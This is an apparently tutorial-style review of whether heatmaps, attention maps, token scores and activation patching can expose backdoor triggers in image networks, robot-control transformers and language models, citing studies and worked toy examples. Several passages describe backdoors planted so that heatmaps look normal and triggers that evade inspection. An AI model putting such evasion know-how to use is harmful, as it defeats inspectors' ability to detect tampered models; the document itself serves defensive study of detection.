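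In another experiment that supports this reading, Ma and colleagues put the same trigger into the training data of an ordinary network without the added connection, and report that the network did not learn to recognise it. The convolutional layers may therefore hardly respond to the trigger. An inspector could find the added connection, which no map of the usual layers shows, by comparing the network's structure with the published design.

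### Maps of models from untrusted sources

Someone who controls a model's training can also make its heatmaps misleading. Fang and Choromanska (2022) showed this in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* for Grad-CAM, for a plain gradient method, and for a method that doesn't use gradients. Their trigger changes the heatmap rather than the label, and they report no significant loss in the network's accuracy. Doan and colleagues' strong heat penalty did harm the network, but it was meant to hide a trigger that changes the label.

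A normal-looking heatmap is therefore weak evidence that a downloaded model has no backdoor. A suspicious map is still worth following up with covering and pasting tests. If the map looks normal, the inspector needs tests that don't depend on it, such as Fu and colleagues' pasting method or a trigger search.

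## Whether a heatmap depends on what the model learned

A heatmap can look right even if it barely depends on the model. A map that merely traced edges would outline a square trigger, but it would look the same for a backdoored network and a clean one, so it would be no use to an inspector. One way to test whether a heatmap depends on the model is to damage the network and see whether the map changes.

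### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared heatmaps from trained networks with heatmaps from the same networks after replacing their weights with random numbers. In one test, they randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input, until nothing the network had learned was left. In another, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. A network's decisions depend on its weights, so a map that stays the same when the weights are randomised can't explain those decisions.

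In another test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training set and can only guess on new pictures. If its heatmaps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they don't depend on how pictures relate to labels.

They used Inception v3, a large ImageNet network that they randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothes. To compare two maps, they ranked the pixels in each by heat and computed the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated maps. They did this separately for signed scores and for their absolute values.

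The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were random. For one network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of the same network with random weights.

The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the scores keep their signs. The correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when the scores were signed, but it stayed high with absolute values, and a person could still make out the bird in the picture after several steps. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture remains visible in the heatmap even when the gradients are random. An inspector who plots absolute values for this method discards much of the information that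 came from the network.

### Why an untrained network draws outlines

Adebayo and colleagues explain the outlines with a simple network that slides one small filter over the picture, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which units near it are active. In this example for one row of pixels, the filter has arbitrary weights of 2 for the left neighbour, 1 for the pixel itself and −2 for the right neighbour. The row continues with the same values on both sides.

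```
pixel            0.2   0.2   0.2   0.2   0.8   0.8   0.8   0.8
filter output    0.2   0.2   0.2  −1.0  −0.4   0.8   0.8   0.8
unit active       1     1     1     0     0     1     1     1
gradient          1     1    −1    −2     2     3     1     1
```

Each pixel affects three units, with weights of −2, 1 and 2. Where all three are active, the pixel's gradient is 1, whether the area is dark or bright. At the edge between dark and bright areas, two units switch off and the gradient changes, so the map marks the edge even though the network has learned nothing. A network not trained on triggers would produce an outline of a square trigger in the same way.

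In a deep network with random weights, the plain gradient looks more like noise, which helps it pass the test. Guided backpropagation still produces a recognisable picture. Zheng and colleagues found that guided maps from an untrained VGG-16 resembled the input more closely than those from a trained one. The trained network's map lost the leaves and branches behind a bird but kept the bird's edges, so training does affect these maps somewhat. They also found that setting most of the weights in the top layers to zero, instead of randomising them, removed much of the map's content. Guided maps are therefore insensitive to randomising the weights, but not to every change in the network.

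### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the pictures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map of a trained network will highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may do so too. The two maps then match even if nothing is wrong with the method.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map should differ depending on what the network learned. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that mattered,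 while the maps of untrained networks looked clearly different. The evidence is mainly example maps, but these are enough to show that guided backpropagation can pass the test. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a map should depend on the model, but they object that a carefully designed version of the test is too easy to pass to distinguish between methods.

A photograph with a trigger resembles these tasks because the trigger alone determines the label, even though the photograph also contains an object. For backdoors, it is therefore more useful to compare heatmaps from a backdoored network and a clean one on the same triggered picture, as *SoK* did for Grad-CAM.

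Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight-randomisation test to rank methods. They compared it with a test that replaces the 30 hottest patches of a picture with blurred copies, one after another, and records how quickly the network's score for the label falls. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation did substantially better on the blurring test than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although it did worse on the randomisation test.

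They give two reasons for the conflict. One is that noise scores well on the randomisation test. A map of random numbers, drawn afresh each time, contains no information about the network, but it gets a perfect score because it has no correlation with the previous map.

The other is that a correct map should partly survive randomisation. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so the lake should stay dark after the top layers become random. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay dominant. Suppose a unit receives two equally large groups of inputs, with those in one group at least five times stronger. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if the weights are random, the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution at most about 6% of the time. In networks with shortcuts around their layers, such as ResNet-34, randomising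 a single layer may hardly change the output, in which case a correct map shouldn't change much either.

Zheng and colleagues dispute the role of strong signals. They computed guided maps from only the strongest 10% of a layer's active units, and again from the weakest 10%. The two maps differed when computed from a low layer but were practically the same when computed from a high one. The cause remains in dispute, but both groups expect guided maps to stay largely the same when the top layers are randomized.

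Binder and colleagues recommend treating the test as pass or fail. If a map fails, it would have looked much the same for a network with random weights, so it isn't evidence of what this network learned. A pass means much less, because random noise would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes an image classifier with built-in heatmaps, reports that its maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomised, and concludes that they show what the model sees. The result rules out only one kind of failure, so it doesn't establish that conclusion.

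### Deletion and insertion curves

In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) checked their Grad-CAM maps both by randomising the weights and by changing the pictures, since each check can catch a different failure. For the second check, they used deletion and insertion curves, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised.

A deletion curve plots the network's confidence in the label as pixels are removed from the full picture, hottest first. If the map is good, confidence falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve plots confidence as pixels are restored to an empty picture, again hottest first, so a good map gives a large area.

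Suppose a picture has four patches, one of which contains a trigger. Map A ranks the trigger's patch first and map B ranks it third. With invented confidences for the target label, the curves are:

| Share of patches removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
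| Insertion, map A | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The area under each curve is the sum of the areas of its steps, each of which is the average confidence at the step's two ends multiplied by its width of 0.25. Map A scores better on both curves. Deletion resembles covering a suspected trigger and insertion resembles pasting it elsewhere, so the two curves can disagree for the same reasons those two tests can.

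A good deletion score doesn't prove that a map is specific to the label. Zheng and colleagues point out that the hottest pixels in a guided map activate many neurons, so removing them would disrupt almost any decision. This would explain how guided backpropagation can do well on deletion but fail the test with random weights.

### Pictures unlike the training data

A network may fail on a photograph full of grey holes simply because an ordinary training set contains nothing like it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained enough information to classify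 most of the pictures, so most of the original fall came from their unfamiliar look.

Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds this retraining into the test. It computes a heatmap for every training and test picture, replaces the hottest pixels, trains new networks from scratch on the altered pictures, and measures their accuracy. If the heatmaps are good, accuracy should fall further than when random pixels are replaced. They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until the 12 useless features were gone.

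In ROAR's results for photographs, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, but a version that squares each noisy gradient before averaging did far better than random. Squaring removes the gradient's sign, as taking the absolute value does, which may help explain why SmoothGrad did better in BackX.

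Retraining takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, for 120 trainings, and used CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too long. ROAR also evaluates a new network instead of the one that produced the maps. If the heatmaps marked the trigger in every poisoned picture, ROAR would remove it and the new network wouldn't learn the backdoor. An inspector would learn about the training data from this, but she seldom has that data and needs to know about the network she is inspecting.

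Another answer is to replace the removed pixels with something closer to what the network saw in training. ROAD, a 2022 variant of ROAR, changes the replacement step for this reason. Februus's repainting does much the same for a different purpose. But a replacement that resembles the missing content too closely may restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that blurring a heatmap usually improves its score on both benchmarks, even though the blur uses only the map and so can't add information about the network. In 81 comparisons over three datasets, a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 and the ROAD score in 78. The shape of the removed area explains much of this. On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when one random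 rectangle of the same total size was removed. Neighbouring pixels hold similar information, so scattered gaps leave most of it in place. Methods that produce smooth maps therefore have an advantage unrelated to the network.

A random map can also score well when the model is not retrained. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) scored heatmaps of VGG-16 with a standard software toolkit. On Selectivity, a measure where lower is better, a random map scored 3.57, compared with 4.84 for integrated gradients and 5.21 for occlusion. This is probably because random removal scatters damage over the whole picture and makes it look unfamiliar sooner. But the random map came last on both measures of whether the heat fell on the labelled object.

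Planted triggers largely avoid this problem because the experimenter can restore the original pixels instead of inventing a replacement. BackX and the recovering rate of Lin and colleagues both work this way. Each restored pixel brings the picture closer to a clean photograph, which is what the network was trained to classify. Restoring a pixel outside a patch trigger changes nothing, so any fall in attack success must come from removing part of the trigger. A picture that still contains part of the trigger can be unlike the training data, though, because that data may not have included partial triggers.

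### How the replacement changes the verdict on breast scans

Most users of heatmaps have no original pixels to restore. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied how much the choice of replacement matters in that case, using a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They kept 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing. They compared seven kinds of heatmap, including a version of Grad-CAM that treats the transformer's patches as cells of a feature map.

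They removed patches in steps of 5% and tried four ways of doing it. Black and white patches had values ten standard deviations below and above the average, beyond anything in the test scans. A third option used the lowest value in each scan. The last, attention masking, needs no replacement colour. It excludes the chosen patches from the exchange of information inside the transformer. These are the areas under the deletion curves for some of the methods, where lower is better:

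| Order of removal | Black | Lowest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best map is hardly better than a random order, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first, looks slightly worse than random. All the black-patch scores are close to one third, roughly what random guessing among three classes would give, which suggests that the first few patches ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. With attention masking, every method in the table is clearly better than random.

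Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the order of the two best methods changes with the replacement. The differences between these methods are small compared with the confidence intervals, so the change in order could be due to chance. The gap between heatmaps and random removal also changes with the replacement, which is much stronger evidence that the replacement matters.

They recommend attention masking because it removes a patch completely and leaves the rest of the scan unchanged. It would also avoid covering a black trigger with black. But it works only for networks that use attention, and missing patches may still be unfamiliar to a network trained only on complete pictures.

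Comparisons between methods can also be unfair if only some of the maps are specific to a label. Raw attention weights give the same map for every label. To remove Grad-CAM's advantage, Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps for all three labels. Its deletion area, where lower is better, rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for attention in the last layer. Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from using the label, which an inspector looking for a trigger needs to do anyway.

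The study covers one network with an accuracy of only 57%. For GMAR, another of the methods, the paper also reports both 0.412 and 0.445 under what appear to be the same conditions. Since nobody knows which parts of a scan the network used, the results can't show which replacement gives the right verdict. Planting a trigger in the scans would provide a known answer to compare with.

### Maps that change when the prediction does not

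A heatmap can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose a program codes black as 1 instead of 0 and adds 1 to every other pixel value too, and someone adjusts the network's constants to compensate. The output is the same for every picture. Take two pixels, where the first is a black trigger pixel and the second is white:

```
                      original              shifted
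pixel values          0, 1                  1, 2
network               2 − 3x₁ + x₂ = 3      4 − 3x₁ + x₂ = 3
gradient              −3, 1                 −3, 1
gradient × value       0, 1                 −3, 2
```

The gradient doesn't change, but its product with the pixel values does. The trigger pixel scores zero in the original coding and has the largest absolute score after the shift. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same scores as the product here, because the network is linear. If the baseline moves with the coding, so that it still represents black, the scores stay at 0 and 1. Anyone who uses a baseline therefore has to check how the network's input is coded.

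Changes to a picture that are too small to see can also alter its heatmap, as in two earlier studies that Poolpol and colleagues cite. In principle, an attacker could use such a change to move the heat away from a trigger without training the network to give misleading maps.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, explain the instability with a network that has a single output unit, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth function. If x changes to x', the gradient map changes by at most

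c · ‖w‖² · ‖x' − x‖

where c is the greatest curvature of H, meaning how fast its slope can change, and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. With c = 0.5, ‖w‖ = 4 and a change of 0.1 in the input, the map can change by up to 0.5 · 16 · 0.1 = 0.8. Halving the weights reduces this to 0.2. ReLU has a sharp corner where the slope jumps, so there the formula gives no limit.

A stable heatmap can still be wrong. An edge detector's map is very stable because a slight change to a picture hardly moves its edges. Guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' test, was more stable than integrated gradients in Zimmermann and Loho's tests. It scored as low as 0.38 on a measure of how strongly maps react to small changes in the input, compared with 1.07 for integrated gradients.

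### Training networks to give steadier maps

Bhusal and colleagues tried to make heatmaps steadier by changing how they trained the network. They started with adversarial training, which finds the small change to each training picture that most increases the network's error and trains the network to give the correct label anyway. They then added a block that takes the feature maps from the first part of the network, blurs and mixes them, and adds the result to the originals.

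Adversarial training concentrated the heat on fewer pixels and made the maps steadier when they added random noise to the pictures. Blurring the feature maps improved the second effect further. They also measured how much a map changes relative to the change in the logits, where lower is better. The table shows this for the input gradient, measured on 1,000 test pictures per dataset that all three networks classified correctly:

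| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Clothes | Map change relative to logits | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Map change relative to logits | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette | Map change relative to logits | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

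Blurring recovers some of the stability that adversarial training loses on this measure, but ordinary training is still best on all three datasets. The same is true for integrated gradients. Accuracy also falls by about 10 points on the first two datasets and by almost 30 on ImageNette, a small selection of ImageNet classes.

In a study, 65 participants rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. These ratings are as much a reason for caution as for confidence, because people also find maps from guided backpropagation convincing. An inspector would have to retrain a suspect network to use this method, and the steadier maps would then describe the retrained network instead of the one she was asked to check.

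## What a heatmap shows about a model's internals

A heatmap can reveal little about how a network works, even if it depends on everything the network learned. Suppose a classifier labels a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign, and the heatmap for that label highlights the square. An inspector might conclude that the square changed this label. She might go further and conclude that the network labels any sign with such a square as a speed-limit sign, or even that particular units in the network detect the square and raise the speed-limit logit. Each of these three conclusions needs a different kind of evidence.

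### An effect, a rule and a mechanism

The claim that the square changed this label is about one picture. The inspector can test it by replacing the square with the original paint and running the network again. The heatmap estimates the result of that test.

A general rule, such as "a yellow square on a sign forces this label", also covers pictures an analyst hasn't tried. To support it, she has to paste the square onto many signs and count how many labels change. She also has to vary the square's colour, size and position, because a rule about yellow squares is too narrow if white ones work just as well. Even then, she can't conclude that the square is the only pattern that forces the label, since searches often find others.

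A mechanism is the series of steps between the picture and the output. Finding it requires measuring units inside the network and changing their values during a run. Some repairs work on the units themselves, for example by removing neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, and their success depends on how the network computes the backdoor.

### Two networks that share their heatmaps

Take the two-cell trigger again, in the version where either cell suffices, so that f = min(1, a + b). Here are two small networks that compute it:

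```
network A:   h = ReLU(1 − a − b)                        f = 1 − h
network B:   u = ReLU(a + b),  v = ReLU(a + b − 1)      f = u − v
```

Pixel values are never negative, so the two outputs are equal for every possible picture. The values inside are very different:

```
picture          a  b      h      u  v      f
clean            0  0      1      0  0      0
one cell         1  0      0      1  0      1
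whole trigger    1  1      0      2  1      1
```

In network A, the trigger switches off a unit that is active on clean pictures, while in network B it switches on units that are otherwise inactive. If a defender removes every unit that is inactive on clean pictures, network A keeps its only unit and its backdoor still works, but network B loses both of its units and outputs 0 for every picture.

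The defender could not have predicted this from a gradient map or by covering parts of the picture. Covering tests use only the outputs, which are the same in both networks, and the gradients are the same too. With a = b = 0.3, each cell has a gradient of 1 in both networks. With the whole trigger present, the gradient is 0 in network A because h is off, and 1 − 1 = 0 in network B. The gradients can differ only at points exactly at the corner of a ReLU, where there is no derivative and the software picks a value.

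SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion, feature ablation, LIME and RISE use only outputs or input gradients, so they can't distinguish the two networks either. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls this property implementation invariance and requires it of any good attribution method. Its reasoning is that training can arrive at different weights for the same function, and the credit each input gets shouldn't depend on which weights training found. This requirement is sensible for explaining an output, but it means these maps can't identify a mechanism.

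Guided backpropagation lacks this property. At a = b = 0.3, it gives both cells a score of 0 in network A, because the gradient arriving at h is −1 and the method discards negative values. In network B it gives both cells a score of 1. DeepLIFT also lacks the property, because the chain rule doesn't generally hold for its ratios of finite changes. But a map that varies with the mechanism doesn't necessarily reveal it. For example, an inspector can't tell from a blank guided-backpropagation map that the trigger works by switching a unit off.

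Two trained networks will rarely compute exactly the same function by chance, but if they give nearly the same outputs on all the covered pictures, their occlusion and RISE maps will also be nearly the same, even if their units are very different.

### What Grad-CAM gains and loses by reading a layer

Grad-CAM uses the values of units inside the network, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Suppose h, u and v are feature maps with a single cell each, and both networks receive the whole trigger. In network A, h has a weight of −1 and a value of 0, so the heat is 0. In network B, u and v have weights of 1 and −1 and values of 2 and 1, so the heat is 2 − 1 = 1. Grad-CAM marks the trigger in network B and shows nothing in network A, although the trigger has the same effect on both outputs.

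A hot cell therefore shows that units at that position in the layer were active and, by the gradient's estimate, raised the label's score. Maps from several layers can also show roughly at which layer a pattern starts to matter, as in the chest X-ray network, where the middle layer's map located the black square best.

But the map becomes a less reliable guide to behaviour, as the blank map for network A shows. It also adds all the feature maps together, so a heat of 1 could come from one unit or from hundreds that partly cancel. To see which units contributed, an inspector can look at the individual terms of the sum. These give her a list of candidate units, which she still has to test.

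### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that some attributions can fail to describe even a model's behaviour. They consider methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of revealing a feature over many combinations of the others.

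The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes within a certain distance of its current value, such as whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise the score. The theorem assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside that range. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this second condition.

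The problem already appears with one feature, where completeness forces the score to be f(x) − f(baseline). Let the baseline be 0 and x = 1, and consider four functions made of two straight pieces that meet at 0.8:

| f(0) | f(0.8) | f(1) | Slope near x = 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A feature can score 1 whether the output rises, falls or stays flat as the feature increases, and it can score 0 even when the slope is steep. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the same for models with many features, where any behaviour near x can occur with any score.

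It follows that, for any rule that turns the scores into a yes-or-no answer,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of reporting an effect that exists, and specificity is the probability of not reporting one that doesn't. Each is taken for the worst model in its group. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 can have a specificity of at most 0.1, the same as answering "yes" at random 90% of the time.

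This is a worst-case result, so a particular trained network may be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all five methods were close to guessing on images.

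The image results are consistent with the successes with planted triggers. Each feature was a single pixel. The researchers sampled ten pixels per picture and, for the main results, changed them by up to 10% of their range. Such a small change to an ordinary photograph probably has almost no effect to detect, whereas a trigger can reverse the label.

Someone looking for a trigger also wants to know what happens when a region returns to its clean state. A complete method gives the exact answer when there is only one feature and the baseline is its clean value. With several features, completeness fixes only the sum of their scores, so integrated gradients could give the two-cell trigger the same scores whether one cell or both were needed.

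The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient because it isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, but how small they must be depends on the function's curvature. For example, C·(x − 1)² has a slope of 0 at x = 1 for every C, but moving x by δ from there changes the value by C·δ².

The theorem also leaves open methods designed for one specific question. The simplest is to run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. Suppose the output changes by at most L times the change in a feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε somewhere within a range δ. Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that never reports an effect when there is none, and that uses n runs to achieve

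sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching an estimated 20,000 or roughly that for ten pixels. Testing one known replacement takes far fewer runs. Covering a suspected trigger takes one, and pasting it onto 100 pictures takes 100.

A separate difficulty is that equally good models can rank two features differently when the features carry the same information. From this, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concludes that no single ranking of both features can be faithful to all of these models. The cells of a trigger always occur together in poisoned pictures, so one network might learn to rely on cell a and another on cell b. A correct heatmap of the first network would then be wrong for the second.

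### Finding a cue nobody suspects

A planted trigger is an easy test in one respect, because the researchers know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know which spurious cue to look for. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.

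The researchers added a visual cue to the training pictures of one class: a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The pictures were X-rays of hands, which the network sorted by bone age, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to pictures from other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class. This measure is very close to the attack success rate. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%.

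To compare heatmaps, they used a measure of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1 and random ones score close to 0. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relying on the tag, tagged X-rays: heatmap and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
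| Normal network, tagged X-rays: heatmap and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Heatmaps from the two networks, X-rays without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the X-ray contained the tag, all four methods highlighted it reasonably well, even for the normal network, which ignored the tag. For the dog photographs, the input gradient matched the tag slightly better in the normal network (0.76) than in the one that relied on the tag (0.71). Heat on a visible object is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that object. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

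The last row concerns a user who has only X-rays without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal the problem. But by their own rule of thumb, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did differ for three of the methods. This may be only because the networks were trained separately, and comparing two normal networks would help to test that. Even so, an inspector usually has no normal network for comparison.

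They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew about possible spurious cues and others didn't. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested a ranking of the most influential training pictures and TCAV, which measures how strongly a label depends on a concept that the user supplies through example pictures. The median answers were:

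| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Spurious network, not warned | Spurious network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the faulty network only when they had a warning and used TCAV. Among people without a warning, SmoothGrad heatmaps lowered the median from 4 to 3, a drop that Adebayo and colleagues mark as statistically significant. The heatmaps may have made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the network.

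*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. It also compares models that have learned a cue with models that haven't. Such a comparison can show that an explanation contains information about the cue, but that doesn't show that a person with only one model would notice it.

Triggers should be somewhat easier to notice than spurious cues. A tag usually appears on X-rays that belong to the class, so the label looks right and nobody has a reason to investigate. A trigger makes the network give an obviously wrong label, so the inspector knows which picture to examine and which label to map. Adebayo and colleagues recommend confirming a suspected cue under the same conditions, using a picture that contains the cue and a map for the label it supports.

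### Attention maps in transformers

Transformers offer another kind of map, called an attention map. Each layer updates the embedding of every patch with a weighted mixture of information from the others, and the attention map shows these weights. The weights come directly from inside the network, but they show only part of the mechanism, because a patch's effect on the mixture also depends on the values being weighted. If one patch has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10, the entire result comes from the patch with the lower weight.

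Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, used attention maps to study backdoors in models that turn a camera image and an instruction into robot arm movements. A trigger, such as a checkerboard in view, makes the arm move dangerously. In the early layers, attention looked much the same with and without the trigger. In the deep layers, it shifted from the objects needed for the task to the trigger.

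The researchers describe this shift as the mechanism that drives the backdoor. Their evidence for the shift consists of example maps, which other explanations would also fit. An early layer might already recognise the checkerboard and change its patch's embedding without affecting the attention weights, and the deep layers might then attend to the patch because of that change. A direct test would be to block attention to the trigger in only the deep layers and check whether the dangerous movement stops.

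The Bera defence gives some indication of how useful attention is. It flags patches whose last-layer embeddings are unusually far from those of clean images, and keeps only those that also receive high attention in the middle and deep layers. A decoder then repaints them. Across two models and four tasks, the attack success rate fell from at least 90% to between 3.33% and 13.33%. Each figure comes from only 30 trials, so 3.33% means one successful attack.

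Li and colleagues also tested the defence with parts removed, scoring each version by the average of its clean performance and its resistance to the attack. On one of the models, the complete system averaged 87.5 across the four tasks, compared with 78.8 without the attention filter and 57.5 without the distance test. Attention helped, but most of the information about the trigger's location came from the embeddings.

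A test on ordinary questions about pictures gives further reason for caution. *AnswerMap* (2026) covered the eighth of each picture that was hottest on the heatmap and counted how often a correct answer changed. On questions about text in pictures, covering the region chosen by the best attention layer changed 18.8% of the answers, compared with 48.8% for occlusion and 8.2% for a random region. On a second set of questions, attention did worse than a random region, changing 3.0% of the answers compared with 4.5%.

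The paper's own method, which did best, shows the model one horizontal or vertical strip of the picture at a time and checks whether the relevant object is in it. It therefore looks for regions sufficient by themselves, whereas occlusion looks for necessary ones. None of these pictures contained triggers, which might attract attention more strongly than ordinary objects.

### Token maps in language models

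Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attribution method can score each token. *Trigger Where It Hurts* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between these scores and the success of triggers. This suggests that token scores contain information about where a model is vulnerable, but the correlation concerns inputs and outputs rather than the model's internals. A token map has the same limitation as the maps of networks A and B if it uses only input gradients or the effect of deleting tokens.

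Text triggers can also be spread across the whole input, like blended triggers in images. A backdoor may respond to a rare sentence structure or a writing style rather than to any single word. A token map made by deleting words one at a time could then give each word a low score, even though rewriting the sentence in another style would disable the backdoor.

### Changing values inside the network

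Activation patching tests a mechanism directly. The inspector runs the network on a clean picture and records the values of some units. She then runs it on the same picture with the trigger added, but replaces those units' values with the clean ones. If the correct label returns, the backdoor's effect on this picture depends on those units. She can also insert the triggered values into a clean run to see whether they are enough to force the target label.

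This distinguishes networks A and B. With the whole trigger present, restoring h to its clean value of 1 changes network A's output from 1 to 0. In network B, restoring both u and v also gives 0, but restoring only v raises the output to 2. This shows that u produces the target score and v limits it, which no gradient map or covering test could have shown.

Patching has some of the same problems as covering pixels. If two units can each carry the backdoor alone, restoring one changes nothing. Replacing only some of the values can also put the network in a state that no picture would produce. In network B, restoring only u gives u = 0, v = 1 and an output of −1, but in a normal run v can never exceed u and the output is never negative.

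An effect from patching also doesn't prove that the patched units are specific to the backdoor. Abad and colleagues' backdoor direction had this problem. A patching experiment needs controls, such as replacing an equal number of other units or inserting values from clean pictures of the target class.

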